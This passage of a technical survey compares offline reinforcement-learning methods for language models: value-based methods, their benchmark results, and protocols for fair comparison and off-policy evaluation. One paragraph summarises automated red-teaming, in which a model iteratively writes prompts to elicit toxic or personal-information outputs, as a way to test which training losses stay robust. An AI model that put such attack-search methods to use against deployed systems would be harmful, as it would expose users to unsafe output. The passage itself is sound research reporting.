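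Kostrikov, Nair and Levine's *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) avoids the problem by never evaluating a step outside the dataset. It trains V separately, on recorded steps only, with a lopsided squared error called the expectile loss. If d = Q(s, a) − V(s), the loss is τ · d² when d is positive and (1 − τ) · d² when it is negative. At τ = 0.5, the V that minimizes the loss is the average Q of the recorded steps. As τ approaches 1, it approaches the highest Q among them.

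For example, suppose 10% of the recorded next steps lead to a score of 1 and the rest to 0. V is then 0.10 at τ = 0.5, 0.21 at 0.7, 0.50 at 0.9 and 0.92 at 0.99. A high τ raises V when good steps are rare in the data, but it also raises V when the network overrates a rare step. *Best-of-Q* (Biré, Santos and Yuan, 2026) reports this problem with web-browsing agents. It uses τ = 0.8 on data in which 82% of runs succeeded, but 0.7 on two datasets with more failures, because higher values made the Q-function overconfident and the agent worse.

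Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL) brought this method to language models in 2022. It learns Q and V for partial texts from a fixed dataset, with an extra penalty that keeps the values of unrecorded tokens low. It doesn't retrain the original model. While that model writes, ILQL changes the probability of each next token to

π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) · exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β)

This is the formula for π* with a token's advantage in place of the response's score. In the support example, suppose each first step were a single token and the reference model asked for the code 20% of the time. The two steps differ in value by 0.3, so at β = 0.1 the odds of asking are multiplied by e³, or about 20, which raises the probability from 20% to 83%. V(s) is the same for every next token, so it cancels here, but training uses it in place of the maximum.

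The user can change β without retraining, as with random targets in conditional training, but the value network has to run alongside the language model for every token. A trainer can avoid this by using the values to train the policy with advantage-weighted regression, as Zhen and colleagues do with Q − V as the advantage. The finished agent then runs without the value network.

### Direct Q-function Optimization

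Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, remove the separate Q-network altogether. Let V(s) be the best result obtainable from the partial text s, counting both the final score and the KL penalties still to come. The ideal policy then satisfies, for every token a that turns s into s′,

β · log[π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

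Training should make a token more likely if it raises the text's expected score and less likely if it lowers it. Direct Q-function Optimization (DQO) replaces π* with the model being trained and minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation, while a second network learns V.

Summing this equation over all the tokens of a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves β · log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = r(x, y) − V(x), where V(x) is β · log Z(x). This is the equation behind Direct Reward Optimization, which is therefore DQO with the whole response as one action. The token-level version can attribute a wrong answer to the step that caused it.

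Ji, Liu and colleagues give one such example, a wrong solution to a word problem about baseball cards. V stayed between 0.60 and 0.80 over the first four segments. It then fell from 0.67 to 0.10 at the fifth, where the model wrote a false equation. At β = 0.1, a fall of that size would make the segment about 290 times less likely. But V later rose to 0.47 while the solution was still wrong. The solution came from the training data, so the value network may have partly memorised its outcome.

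For the experiments, they sampled 20 solutions to each training problem from the model they were about to train. One model was Gemma-1.1-7B. The other was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had first fine-tuned to write long solutions. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the most probable token chosen at each step except on AIME 2024, where they averaged 30 samples per problem:

| Training | Gemma, GSM8K | Gemma, MATH | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, MATH | Qwen, AIME 2024 |
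|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 17.0 | 76.6 | 58.6 | 14.3 |
| Correct solutions only | 53.6 | 21.7 | 82.0 | 71.4 | 23.1 |
| DPO | 63.5 | 23.2 | 82.0 | 68.2 | 17.4 |
| Direct Reward Optimization | 62.9 | 24.6 | 79.9 | 66.9 | 17.0 |
| DQO | 64.5 | 24.9 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 25.3 |

DQO led in every column. It beat Direct Reward Optimization by a small margin on Gemma and a much larger one on Qwen. Qwen's solutions were far longer, and token-level credit should matter most in long solutions. However, plain filtering also beat Direct Reward Optimization on Qwen, by 2 to 6 points, so the whole-response method may simply have trained badly there. DQO beat filtering on Qwen by 1 to 3 points.

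The ablations make it less clear that planning caused the gains. A constant λ sets the training target for V. At λ = 0 the target is the network's own prediction one token later, and at λ = 1 it is the actual outcome of the same response, with no backup through intermediate values. λ = 1 worked best, and lowering it to just 0.95 cut Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K from 64.5% to 60.2%. The best version therefore trained V at each step to predict how that same response ended, which is closer to Monte Carlo regression than to the recombination in the support example. Importance weights, capped at e, mattered about as much, since removing them from both losses lowered accuracy to 58.7%.

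Step-level scores improved accuracy only slightly. Ji, Liu and colleagues cut off each failed solution at successive points and sampled 20 completions from each point. If any completion was correct, they gave partial credit to the text up to that point. This raised Gemma's accuracy by 0.5 points on GSM8K and 0.3 on MATH, but required a great deal of extra sampling before training.

### Choosing each step with a value function

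Planning at inference can be as simple as proposing a few actions and taking the one with the highest Q-value. Biré and colleagues left the agent's model unchanged, had it propose three actions at each step, and trained only a small network to rank them. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, success rose from 38.8% to 55.7% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 82.4% to 88.8% with GPT-4.1. Choosing randomly among the three actions gave 40.3% and 72.1%, so the ranking produced the gain. They collected the data in rounds, using each Q-function to gather better runs for training the next, so the method needs more than a single fixed dataset. The ranking network also can't select an action the model never proposes. This was the main obstacle on a flight-search task that the Qwen agent always failed.

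In *QLASS*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) combine this kind of selection with a search tree built before training. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on expert runs. The agent then attempted each training task several times, with some attempts branching off from an intermediate step of an earlier one. These attempts form a tree whose branches share exact prefixes, which provides the repeated states that ordinary logs lack. Building the tree requires an environment that can return to an earlier point, which is possible in a simulator but not with a customer who has already received a bad answer.

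Only the last step of each branch receives a reward. Working backwards, the method gives each earlier step a value of γ = 0.9 times the highest value among its recorded next steps. A success ten steps later therefore counts 0.35 times as much as an immediate one, which favours short solutions. The method then rescales the values in each tree to run from 0 to 1 and trains a network, QNet, to predict them. At inference, the agent samples two candidates for each step and takes the one QNet rates higher.

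The table shows average reward, multiplied by 100, on an online-shopping simulator and on unseen tasks in the two environments that Zhen and colleagues used:

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert runs | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| Adding the agent's own successful runs | 63.6 | 54.3 | 66.4 |
| PPO, an online method | 64.2 | 51.7 | 29.1 |
| Best of six runs, chosen by true reward | 67.9 | 57.6 | 69.4 |
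| ETO, DPO on pairs of good and bad runs | 67.4 | 65.0 | 72.4 |
| QLASS | 70.3 | 66.4 | 82.8 |

The filtering approach, which adds successful runs, helped very little. Learning from failures as well helped more, and ETO did this without search at inference. QLASS beat ETO by only 1.4 points in ScienceWorld and 2.9 in WebShop, but by a clearer margin in ALFWorld. Lin and colleagues describe an ALFWorld agent that cooled a lettuce and put it on the counter as asked, then kept opening and closing the fridge until it ran out of steps. QNet assigned closing the fridge a value of only 0.10, and the agent guided by QNet stopped in time.

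The ranking changes with fewer expert runs. When Lin and colleagues cut the WebShop demonstrations from 1,938 to 1,000, the fine-tuned agent's score fell from 63.1 to 21.7, and the score for the best of six runs fell from 67.9 to 47.1. QLASS still reached 67.3 and ETO 66.7. Both methods learn from the agent's own attempts, and this made up for the missing demonstrations about equally well in each case.

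When a sampled branch ends with zero reward, QLASS stops expanding the steps on it. A good first step followed by one mistake then keeps a value of zero, so QLASS loses some of the same steps that a filter would. When guided generation produces several runs, the published procedure keeps the one with the highest true reward. That reward is available in a simulator, but an agent shopping for a real customer would have to choose without it.

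### Revising a thought instead of searching

In *Planning without Search*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025) use learned values to criticise an agent's plans. The agent, built on GPT-4, writes a short thought about its strategy before each action. A critic estimates how likely that thought is to lead to particular outcomes, and the agent may then revise it. GPT-4 needs no further training, so the method works with models available only through a paid service.

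The critic learns Q(s, a, g), where s is the situation, a is the thought and g is a goal, which is a possible later situation. Each goal in the training data is a random later point from the same trajectory, and the reward is 1 when the agent reaches it. A language model turns summaries of the history into vectors, and the critic is trained on these vectors with implicit Q-learning. The critic can therefore be a network with only two hidden layers. Similar situations have similar vectors even if their wording differs.

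At inference, GPT-4 generates two good and two bad outcomes of its thought, and the critic scores each. In one test, the agent was trying to persuade a sceptical person to give to a children's charity and planned to describe the charity's achievements. The critic gave a value of 0.11 to the person becoming interested and 0.58 to the person remaining unconvinced. The agent then offered financial reports instead.

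These numbers aren't quite probabilities, because with τ above 0.5, V gives more weight to the recorded steps that most often led to the outcome. This weighting is right for a good outcome, since the agent will keep trying to reach it, but it overstates the risk of a bad outcome because it gives too much weight to later steps that lead there.

The training data came from weaker agents: 2,500 games of Avalon, in which players deduce each other's hidden roles, 2,500 charity conversations with an average donation of $0.21, and shopping runs for about 12,000 instructions. The table gives averages over 100 test runs. The search methods simulated 30 possible futures before each decision:

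| Method | WebShop score | Avalon wins (%) | Average donation ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with written thoughts | 55.1 | 21 | 0.54 |
| General tree search | 74.9 | 38 | 0.78 |
| Search designed for the task | 77.1 | 42 | 0.74 |
| Critic without goals | 55.4 | 25 | 0.53 |
| Full method | 78.2 | 47 | 0.87 |

The full method's lead over the best search could be due to chance on Avalon and is negligible on WebShop, but it decided in 5 or 6 seconds, while the specialised searches took 46 and 62. When general tree search was limited to five simulated futures, its performance dropped to about the level of GPT-4 alone. Some of the compared methods use other base models, so the fairest comparison is with plain GPT-4, which the full method beats by a large margin.

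The row without goals shows a version in which the critic gave GPT-4 only a single estimate of success. On two of the three tasks, that agent did no better than one with no critic. The critic apparently helped by describing what might go wrong. Hong and colleagues also tried letting GPT-4 pick one of five thoughts instead of revising, which scored 55.6, 28 and 0.61. They didn't test choosing the thought with the highest Q, as Biré and colleagues do with actions, so this result isn't evidence against ranking by Q. Another language model simulated the donors, and each task needed its own critic.

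### When outcome scores are enough

In the support example, each step had its own reward. If the log held only the totals, a simple backup would credit 0.7 to the update and 0.3 to the new card. Both first steps would then have a value of 0.7, even though asking is better.

More varied data can solve this. The dataset could include a third kind of conversation, in which the assistant orders a reinstallation and then a new card, for a total score of 0. Comparing it with the other two shows that the update adds 0.7 and asking adds 0.3, so the unseen combination should score 1.0. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) presents a general method based on this idea. The method estimates unobserved rewards for each step that sum to the trajectory's score, learns values from them, and uses more cautious estimates where there is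 little data.

If the true score is a sum of step rewards between 0 and 1, about H⁴C/ε² trajectories are provably enough to come within ε of the best policy, where H is the number of steps. No method can improve on the H⁴ in the worst case. With a reward for every step, the known lower bound is H³/ε². Outcome-only scores therefore require up to H times as many trajectories, or roughly ten times as many for a ten-step task. Comparisons between pairs of whole trajectories give the same leading rate, with different constants.

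C measures coverage step by step, as the largest ratio of how often the best policy takes a step in some state to how often the data does. When the three kinds of conversation are equally common, asking and updating each occur in a third of the data, so C is 3, even though the complete best conversation never occurs. Needing only step-by-step coverage is the formal advantage of planning over filtering. This advantage disappears if the state is the full text, because the final state then includes every earlier step, and covering it means covering the whole conversation. The theorem also assumes that the chosen networks can represent the true rewards and values.

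The result changes if a single wrong step makes the whole trajectory fail. Suppose each step has one right and one wrong option, the data chooses at random, and a trajectory scores 1 only if every step is right. Almost all trajectories score 0, whether they contain one mistake or many. Ren and Xie prove that getting within 1/8 of the best policy can then take at least 2^(H−2) trajectories, about 262,000 for 20 steps, even though C is only 2. A mathematical proof resembles this case, since one false step can invalidate the rest. The bound is this large because successes are exponentially rare. A model that solves a fifth of its problems produces many informative successes, so outcome scores can work well for it.

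### Deciding whether to plan

Whether planning is worth adding depends first on the length of the task. If the model writes one short answer and receives no new information while writing it, a whole-response loss is simpler and nearly as effective. Planning helps more when the task involves several separate decisions and the failed trajectories contain some good ones. Reading a few dozen failures will usually show whether they contain good decisions to recombine or went wrong from the start, in which case planning has little to work with.

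Learned values are more useful when outcomes are random, because Q can average over the different replies that followed similar steps, whereas return conditioning can teach the model to imitate steps that scored well by luck. But averaging works only if the value function generalises across similar steps. The trainer should hold out some trajectories and check whether V, given the first half of each one, predicts the final score better than the average for that task. If it doesn't, backing up its predictions will only spread their errors.

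Scores for individual steps are worth collecting when success requires every step to be right and the current model rarely succeeds. Otherwise, outcome scores with more trajectories may be cheaper. In both cases, the value function should learn from all the data, including failed trajectories. As with the regression losses, unsafe steps should stay in the data with low scores, because otherwise the value function would have to extrapolate their value from other steps.

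The best way to use the learned values depends on how much computation is available at inference. If there is none to spare, the values can set the weights in training, through advantage-weighted regression or DQO. If there is enough to generate two or three candidates at each step, a small network that ranks them is the easiest addition, and it leaves the original model unchanged. Revising a thought suits a strong model that the developer can't train. Tree search before training makes sense only where the environment can be reset.

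All planning at inference favours steps with high predicted values, including steps whose values are overestimated, so it is another form of the over-optimisation problem. Taking the best of N candidates moves the policy by at most log N − (N − 1)/N nats per step. For three candidates, this limit is 0.43 nats per step, or 4.3 nats over ten steps. A developer can start with two candidates and add more while comparing predicted values with true outcomes on test tasks. If the predicted values keep rising but the outcomes stop improving, the search has gone beyond what the value function learned from the data.

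## Comparing objectives fairly

Training one model with each loss and comparing their scores alone doesn't show which loss is better. Every loss has a setting that controls how far it moves the policy from the reference model, such as the threshold of a filter or the β of exponential weighting. In the running example, the filter with a threshold of 0.5 reaches an average score of 0.77, while exponential weighting with β = 0.5 reaches 0.56. But the filter moves the policy 1.20 nats from the reference model, and the weighting moves it 0.17 nats. When β is lowered to 0.15, the weighting reaches 0.79 at 1.10 nats, so it scores higher than the filter while moving the policy less.

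To compare losses fairly, a developer trains models with each loss at several strengths, starting from the same model and using the same data. Each loss gets the same number of tuning runs and several random seeds. The developer then collects new responses from every trained model and rates them with a scorer that was not used in training. Finally, the developer plots score against KL divergence from the reference model and reports capability, diversity and length alongside the graph.

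### Curves instead of single models

For the running example, the two curves pass through these points:

| Filter threshold | KL (nats) | Average score | β of the weighting | KL (nats) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 1.10 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 1.54 | 0.85 |

At 0.5 nats, weighting leads by about 0.10. Its lead is 0.04 at 1.20 nats, and the two policies are equal at 2.30 nats because both always answer D. Comparing a single pair of models would give only one of these gaps, or a misleading mixture of two.

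No policy can lie above the weighting curve here, because π* has the highest possible expected score at its divergence. This comparison assumes that the model fits its target exactly. Real networks fall below the curve by amounts that depend on the loss and have to be measured experimentally.

To measure the divergence, the developer samples responses from the trained model and averages log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). For the model trained at β = 0.15, this difference has a standard deviation of about 1.1 across responses, so 1,000 responses give the divergence to within about 0.07 nats. The responses must come from the trained model, because the same average over responses from the reference model is never positive, however far apart the two models are. Divergence also adds up over tokens, so a model that writes longer answers usually has a larger one, which is a reason to report length alongside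 it.

### What to hold equal

Each objective should start from the same dataset, before any filtering. If a filter keeps 30% of the examples, the model trains on less distinct text, as it would in practice. The developer can still give each loss the same number of training tokens by making more passes over the filtered data. Some losses need extra resources, such as reference responses for quantiles or a second network for values, and the comparison should account for them.

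Baselines taken from earlier papers often start from a different model. Anand and colleagues compare their smallest Qwen model with two earlier systems trained by reinforcement learning, CodeRL and PPOCoder. With five attempts at each competition problem, the Qwen model gained 2.6 percentage points over its starting version, and the other two gained 0.8 and 1.0. But the earlier systems started from a different, 770-million-parameter model and trained on a different set of problems, so the comparison can't show how much the offline loss contributed.

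*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares 51 algorithms in one codebase, with the same model family, data and optimiser, changing only the loss. The ranking of the algorithms inverted between model sizes, so an algorithm that does best at one size needs another test before anyone relies on it at a larger one.

One loss can appear better than another only because it was tuned more. Suppose two losses are equally good, and their scores vary between settings with a standard deviation of three points. If one loss gets 54 tries and the other eight, the best model from the first will score about 2.6 points higher on average. Tuning budgets have changed rankings in control tasks, such as steering simulated robots. In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021), the order of two methods reversed once the experimenter could test eight or more policies in the real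 environment.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that most of the improvement from tuning came within the first 25 to 50 trials. But on tasks with continuous actions, the ranking of the algorithms still depended on the tuning budget after scores had begun to level off. The choice of settings also caused more variation than the random seed, so running three seeds at one badly chosen learning rate gives a precise estimate of performance at that rate but doesn't show how well the algorithm performs when tuned.

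*Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares optimisers using a routine that could also be used to compare offline objectives. Each optimiser gets the same number of tuning trials, 50 or 100 depending on the dataset, and each trial runs for 20% of the full training length. The best setting is then trained at full length with three seeds, and the paper reports the final result instead of the best one during training. Short trials are riskier for offline losses with negative weights, since a setting that looks best early may collapse later.

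### What to measure besides the score

The training score can rise while other abilities get worse, and testing only the trained task would miss the decline. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct online on open-ended chat requests alone. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as judge, rose from 32.0% to 62.8%, while its accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%.

Measuring diversity requires new samples from every trained model. The entropy of the next-token distribution measures how varied a model's choices are. In the same study, it fell sharply during online training on mathematics but seemed stable during offline training. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that they measured offline entropy on responses from the starting model, so they could have missed a fall. For tasks with checkable answers, pass@k is a more practical measure, because a model that has lost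 variety gains little from extra attempts.

The number of test problems limits how small a difference in accuracy is worth discussing. If two models differ in correctness on 20% of 500 problems, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is two percentage points, so a two-point lead could easily be chance. This calculation leaves out the variation between training runs that use the same loss but different seeds.

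The right measure also depends on whether the model will be trained further. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several offline objectives before and after later online training. For one 1.7-billion-parameter model, the objective that scored best before online training produced the worst model after it. TailSFT showed some losses in single-attempt accuracy before online training and gains after it. A developer who plans an online stage should compare the models at the end of that stage.

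### The 2023 pretraining benchmark

Korbak and colleagues ran an early side-by-side comparison of offline losses in 2023. The comparison is now dated, since its models had 124 million parameters and the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, from 2019. But it covered several kinds of loss under one protocol, while many later papers test their own method only against similar ones.

They trained models from scratch with ordinary maximum likelihood and with five objectives that use scores: conditional training, filtering, unlikelihood, reward-weighted regression and advantage-weighted regression. Each model saw 3.32 billion tokens, and the filtered models repeated the surviving documents to reach that number. There were three tasks:

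| Aim | Training text | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid offensive text | 1.95 million documents | A classifier's probability that the text is toxic |
| Avoid personal information | 1.95 million documents | Names, addresses and similar items detected, per character |
| Follow Python's style guide | 1.5 million code files | Style violations, per character |

For each model, they generated 4,096 texts and averaged the scorer's output, where lower is better. To estimate general ability, they measured the model's KL divergence from GPT-3, or from a code model for the Python task. This estimates how closely a small model matches a much stronger one, so lower is again better. It differs from the KL on a score-against-KL curve, which measures how far a model has moved from its reference model, because a model trained from scratch has no reference model.

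Average toxicity fell from 0.0141 with maximum likelihood to 0.0011 with conditional training. Conditional training was also the only score-based objective that no other beat at both avoiding unwanted text and preserving general ability on any of the three tasks. Filtering came first or second in avoiding unwanted text and did best on Python style, but it lost the most general ability of any method on two of the three tasks. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but barely affected Python style or personal information.

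Reward weighting and advantage weighting improved only slightly on maximum likelihood and significantly reduced general ability. The choice of β may explain part of this. At β = 1, a sentence that is 90% likely to be toxic gets a weight of 0.41 relative to a harmless one, so the model still learns a lot from it. At β = 0.1, the relative weight is 0.0001, and the loss acts almost like a filter on sentences. Exponential weighting could therefore, in principle, have come close to a method that worked well, and its weak result reflects the settings and the training as well as the form of the loss.

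Other tests mostly favoured conditional training. It slightly outperformed maximum likelihood on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the score-based objectives did worse than maximum likelihood, except that filtering matched it when the model had 100 attempts per problem. Conditional training and filtering made the generated text somewhat less diverse, and the other three objectives made it slightly more repetitive, but none caused a collapse.

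Korbak and colleagues also had another language model search for prompts that would make the trained models misbehave, a practice called red-teaming. In each of ten rounds, they gave it four earlier prompts, mostly successful ones, and it wrote 20 new ones. After ten rounds, conditional training still did up to ten times better than maximum likelihood on toxicity and personal information. Unlikelihood training was the most robust method on toxicity and the least robust on personal information. Results for every score-based objective were still getting worse in the tenth round, so a more persistent attacker would have found more misbehavior.

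Finally, they tested whether scores help more when used throughout pretraining or only at the end. They took maximum-likelihood models that had seen 50% or 90% of the data and switched to a score-based objective for roughly the remaining tokens. On personal information, conditional training from the start reached 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for conditional fine-tuning on 1.66 billion tokens and 0.0023 for conditional fine-tuning on about 330 million. Under red-teaming, the model trained with labels from the start took ten rounds to get as bad as a fine-tuned one was after one round. They left out online reinforcement learning because they couldn't get competitive results from it, so the experiment provides no evidence about online training.

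The main weakness is that the same scorers were used to label the training data, choose the settings and evaluate the results, including the red-teaming. If the toxicity classifier misses some kinds of abuse, a model could keep producing them and still score very well. The thirteenfold reduction therefore measures only the toxicity that the classifier detects.

Later work supports some of the conclusions. Rathi and Radford, who filtered medical tokens for models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, also found that filtering works during pretraining and that it works better on smaller units than on whole documents. Korbak and colleagues note that Google's PaLM 2 got good results on toxicity with labels on only a fraction of its pretraining data. Slinko and colleagues' best coding agent trained on failed runs with the harmful steps masked, which supports the finding that low-scored text is worth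 keeping.

The ranking of the losses has held up less well. In Luo and colleagues' offline experiments on reasoning, conditioning on feedback did slightly worse than fine-tuning on correct answers. In Mukherjee and colleagues' work, weighting conversations by reward did better than filtering them when the model wrote out its thinking. These tasks differ from pretraining in almost every respect, so the results don't refute the 2023 ranking, but they are good reasons not to assume it applies to fine-tuning.

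### A more recent protocol

Matrenok and colleagues' comparison of QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO is a good example of current practice. They trained 225 models with each method. For chat, they trained 54 candidates per method for each combination of starting model and dataset, using nine pairs of learning rate and β in each of six data settings. The settings varied in whether the model was first fine-tuned on the better responses, and whether the training responses came from the dataset or from the model itself. The same reward model scored the data for all four methods, so no method had better information than another. They used validation prompts to choose which candidate to keep, then measured the result on separate test prompts with three seeds.

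Testing several settings mattered because the best data source depended on β, which a study using only one value would have missed. For QRPO on one dataset, the model's own responses were better at β = 0.1, while responses from a stronger model gave the best results overall at β = 0.003. Matrenok and colleagues say research papers usually get their best results in this second regime, although it wouldn't be stable in a large training pipeline.

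They also reported scores with and without an adjustment for length. For the Llama model trained on the UltraFeedback dataset, QRPO won 65.6% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons and SimPO won 39.2% before the adjustment, compared with 49.8% and 47.0% after it. The adjustment reduced QRPO's lead from 26.4 points to 2.8, so reporting only the unadjusted scores would have made the improvement look much larger.

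The protocol has two weaknesses. The reward model that scored the training data also supplied one of the two main test scores, although AlpacaEval 2 uses a different judge. The main results also report only the selected model for each method, so readers can't tell which method scores higher at equal divergence from the starting model.

### Judging a policy from old data

All these protocols generate new text to test the trained models. Off-policy evaluation is meant to avoid this by estimating a new policy's score from the recorded responses alone. In principle, the developer can weight each recorded score by w = π(y|x)/μ(y|x), as in importance-weighted training, and average the results.

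As in training, these weights become unstable for long responses. The weight of a 200-token response is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, if a new policy makes each token 5% more likely, and about 0.00004 if it makes each token 5% less likely. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the same exponential growth with the number of tokens, and *VESPO* (2026) notes that the variance of the weights also grows exponentially.

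Usually some tokens become more likely and others less, which helps, but not enough for long responses. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The effective sample size is then 14% of the data for 200-token responses, but only one response in 22,000 for 1,000-token responses. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves more generally that the squared error can grow as fast as 2^H over H decisions. Dividing by the total weight, a common way to steady the estimate, doesn't remove this exponential growth.

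Taking the geometric mean of the token ratios keeps the weights near one but makes them incorrect. If every token became 5% more likely, a 200-token response and a 2,000-token response would both get a weight of 1.05, although their true weights differ by a factor of 10³⁸.

When the data comes from a different model, the two models may split text into different tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that token probability ratios between such models are meaningless and recommends computing the old probabilities with the model being trained. These ratios can be used in a training loss, as in Qin and Springenberg's experiment, but they can't correct an evaluation for how often the other model wrote each response.

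*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested these estimates on 4,961 real user prompts and five policies, one of which was deliberately unhelpful. The task was to tell which of two policies was better, with GPT-5's ratings as the truth. Standard importance weighting was right for 38% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. Stabilising the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% to over 80% of the data, but accuracy rose only to 47%. Scoring new responses from each policy with a cheap judge, calibrated on some of GPT-5's ratings, was right for 94% of pairs.

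They had expected the stabilised weights to work, and they attribute the failure to poor coverage. The new policy's typical responses were so rare in the old data that no reweighting could recover their scores. In the running example, a log without D would give π* at β = 0.1 an estimated score of 0.68 instead of 0.85. If D were a harmful answer that scored zero, the estimate would still be 0.68, but the true value would be 0.15.

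Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking what share of the logged responses would be typical of the new policy. They define the typical region as the 90% of the new policy's own responses with the highest per-token likelihood, and they advise against relying on the log if less than 70% of the logged responses fall inside it. The share was 19% to 49% for policies that differed meaningfully from the one that wrote the data. Logged data may still be enough for short outputs, for a choice among a few tools, or for a policy that has hardly changed.

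The alternative is cheap for most language models, because generating text costs little compared with having an expert grade it. Landesberg and Narayan fit an increasing function from the cheap judge's score to the expensive rating, with an optional correction for length, and apply it to new responses. With expensive ratings for only 5% of the prompts, this method ranked 99% of pairs correctly at one fourteenth of the cost. The calibration has to be checked for each policy. A small sample of expensive ratings showed that the calibrated scores for the unhelpful policy were too high by 0.31 on average. The expensive rater was itself a language model, GPT-5, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with GPT-5, and people might disagree with both GPT-5 and the calibrated scores.

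### Fresh samples in model selection

Choosing settings or checkpoints by testing new responses is a hidden use of online data, because the finished model depends on those responses even though they are not used in the loss. Korbak and colleagues chose their thresholds and temperatures this way, and Matrenok and colleagues chose among 54 candidates. This is sensible engineering, but it means that only part of the procedure is offline.

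The choice of checkpoint can greatly change the reported score. Anand and colleagues publish a full sweep for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with 60 results covering six learning rates and ten epochs. The model scored 13% on MBPP before training. Testing every checkpoint and reporting the best gives 54%, while always using the last epoch gives at most 21%, whatever the learning rate.

If each test used 500 problems, the sweep generated and scored 30,000 new programs, while the training set contained 8,321. Choosing one of 60 checkpoints uses at most six bits of information from those scores, far less than training on the 30,000 programs would. But in this case, that choice makes the difference between a large success and a failure. Selection also raises the best score by luck. If all 60 checkpoints were 50% accurate and their errors were independent, the best would score about 55%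 on 500 problems. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on a separate test set removes this inflation, but the checkpoint was still chosen using online data.

Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, found that many papers on control tasks rely on such selection without reporting how much testing it took. They distinguish four settings:

- training one policy and deploying it without any online test;
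- training several and choosing between them in tests before deployment;
- choosing between them after deployment, from how well they perform;
- continuing to train on new data after deployment.

They also define a method as an algorithm and a fixed range for each setting, so a researcher can't choose a new range for every task and present the results as one method.

Their protocol shows how much testing it takes to select a good policy. They train 20 policies with settings drawn at random from the fixed range, then repeatedly pick eight of them and simulate a tuner who can run only N test episodes. The tuner sees one noisy result at a time and decides which policy to test next. They report the true average score of the policy that looks best after N episodes and plot it against N. For text, N would be the number of new responses scored. A loss that works with almost any setting does well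 at small N, while one that is sensitive to its settings needs many tests before the tuner finds its best policy.

A developer who can't test new responses at all has to choose the settings and stopping point in advance, using another dataset or measurements on held-out recorded text. Most published offline results don't show how well a loss performs under those conditions.

### Offline against online training

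If fresh samples are available for selection, they are also available for training, so online training belongs in the comparison. The clearest evidence on accuracy comes from studies that trained the same model both ways:

| Study and test | Offline loss | Offline (%) | Online (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanchantin and colleagues, Math500 | DPO | 53.7 | 58.7 |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, AMC23 | DPO | 28.8 | 32.9 |
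| Lanchantin and colleagues, AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as judge | DPO | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| Chaudhry, counting problems | Filtering | 69.6 | 78.8 |
| Cook and colleagues, multi-turn mathematics | Filtering | 67.1 | 69.9 |

Online training scored higher in every comparison, by three to nine points on problems with checkable answers and by 23 points on chat. The chat gap depends on the judge, and it was 30 points when an older GPT-4 model did the judging. AMC23 is a small set of competition problems with standard errors of five to seven points, so that row is weak evidence by itself.

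*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) found a similar advantage in fluency. With the same base model, training data and number of samples, online training kept a Norwegian model more fluent than supervised fine-tuning on translated text. But the translated text has no scores, so this is evidence against imitating awkward data more than against offline reinforcement learning.

The table's only offline methods are DPO and filtering, and newer losses do better. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, offline DPO brought Qwen3-4B-Base to 69.4% on MATH500, while Future Policy Approximation, another offline loss, brought it to 74.5%. That five-point difference is as large as the one between offline and online DPO in the table's first row. The models differ, so one difference can't be subtracted from the other, but part of the apparent disadvantage of offline training probably comes from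 using an older loss.

Oh and colleagues also compared computing time on the same two H200 GPUs. Their offline method reached 73% on MATH500 after about three hours, one to generate the data and two to train. DAPO, an improved version of GRPO that trains online, needed about 17 hours to reach a similar level. The advantage grows with tuning because offline runs can reuse the data. At these rates, ten offline runs would take 21 hours, compared with 170 for ten online runs. The comparison only measures how quickly each method reached a given accuracy, so online training might still end up higher with more time.

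Chaudhry got the opposite result because he matched the number of sampled answers instead of the hours, and GRPO could sample new answers as the model improved. Matching the number of scored responses is fairer when every score needs an expert or a slow experiment, and online training may make better use of each response. Matching the hours is fairer when scoring is automatic and GPU time is the limit, and offline training looks much better in that comparison.

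Offline training takes even less compute with existing datasets, because nobody has to generate the responses. Ten epochs on CodeNet took Anand and colleagues 35 minutes for their smallest model and between 2.5 and 6.5 hours for the others, all on one GPU. These times exclude the learning-rate search and checkpoint testing, which their results show to be essential. Trying five learning rates on the smallest model would take about three hours, which is still modest.

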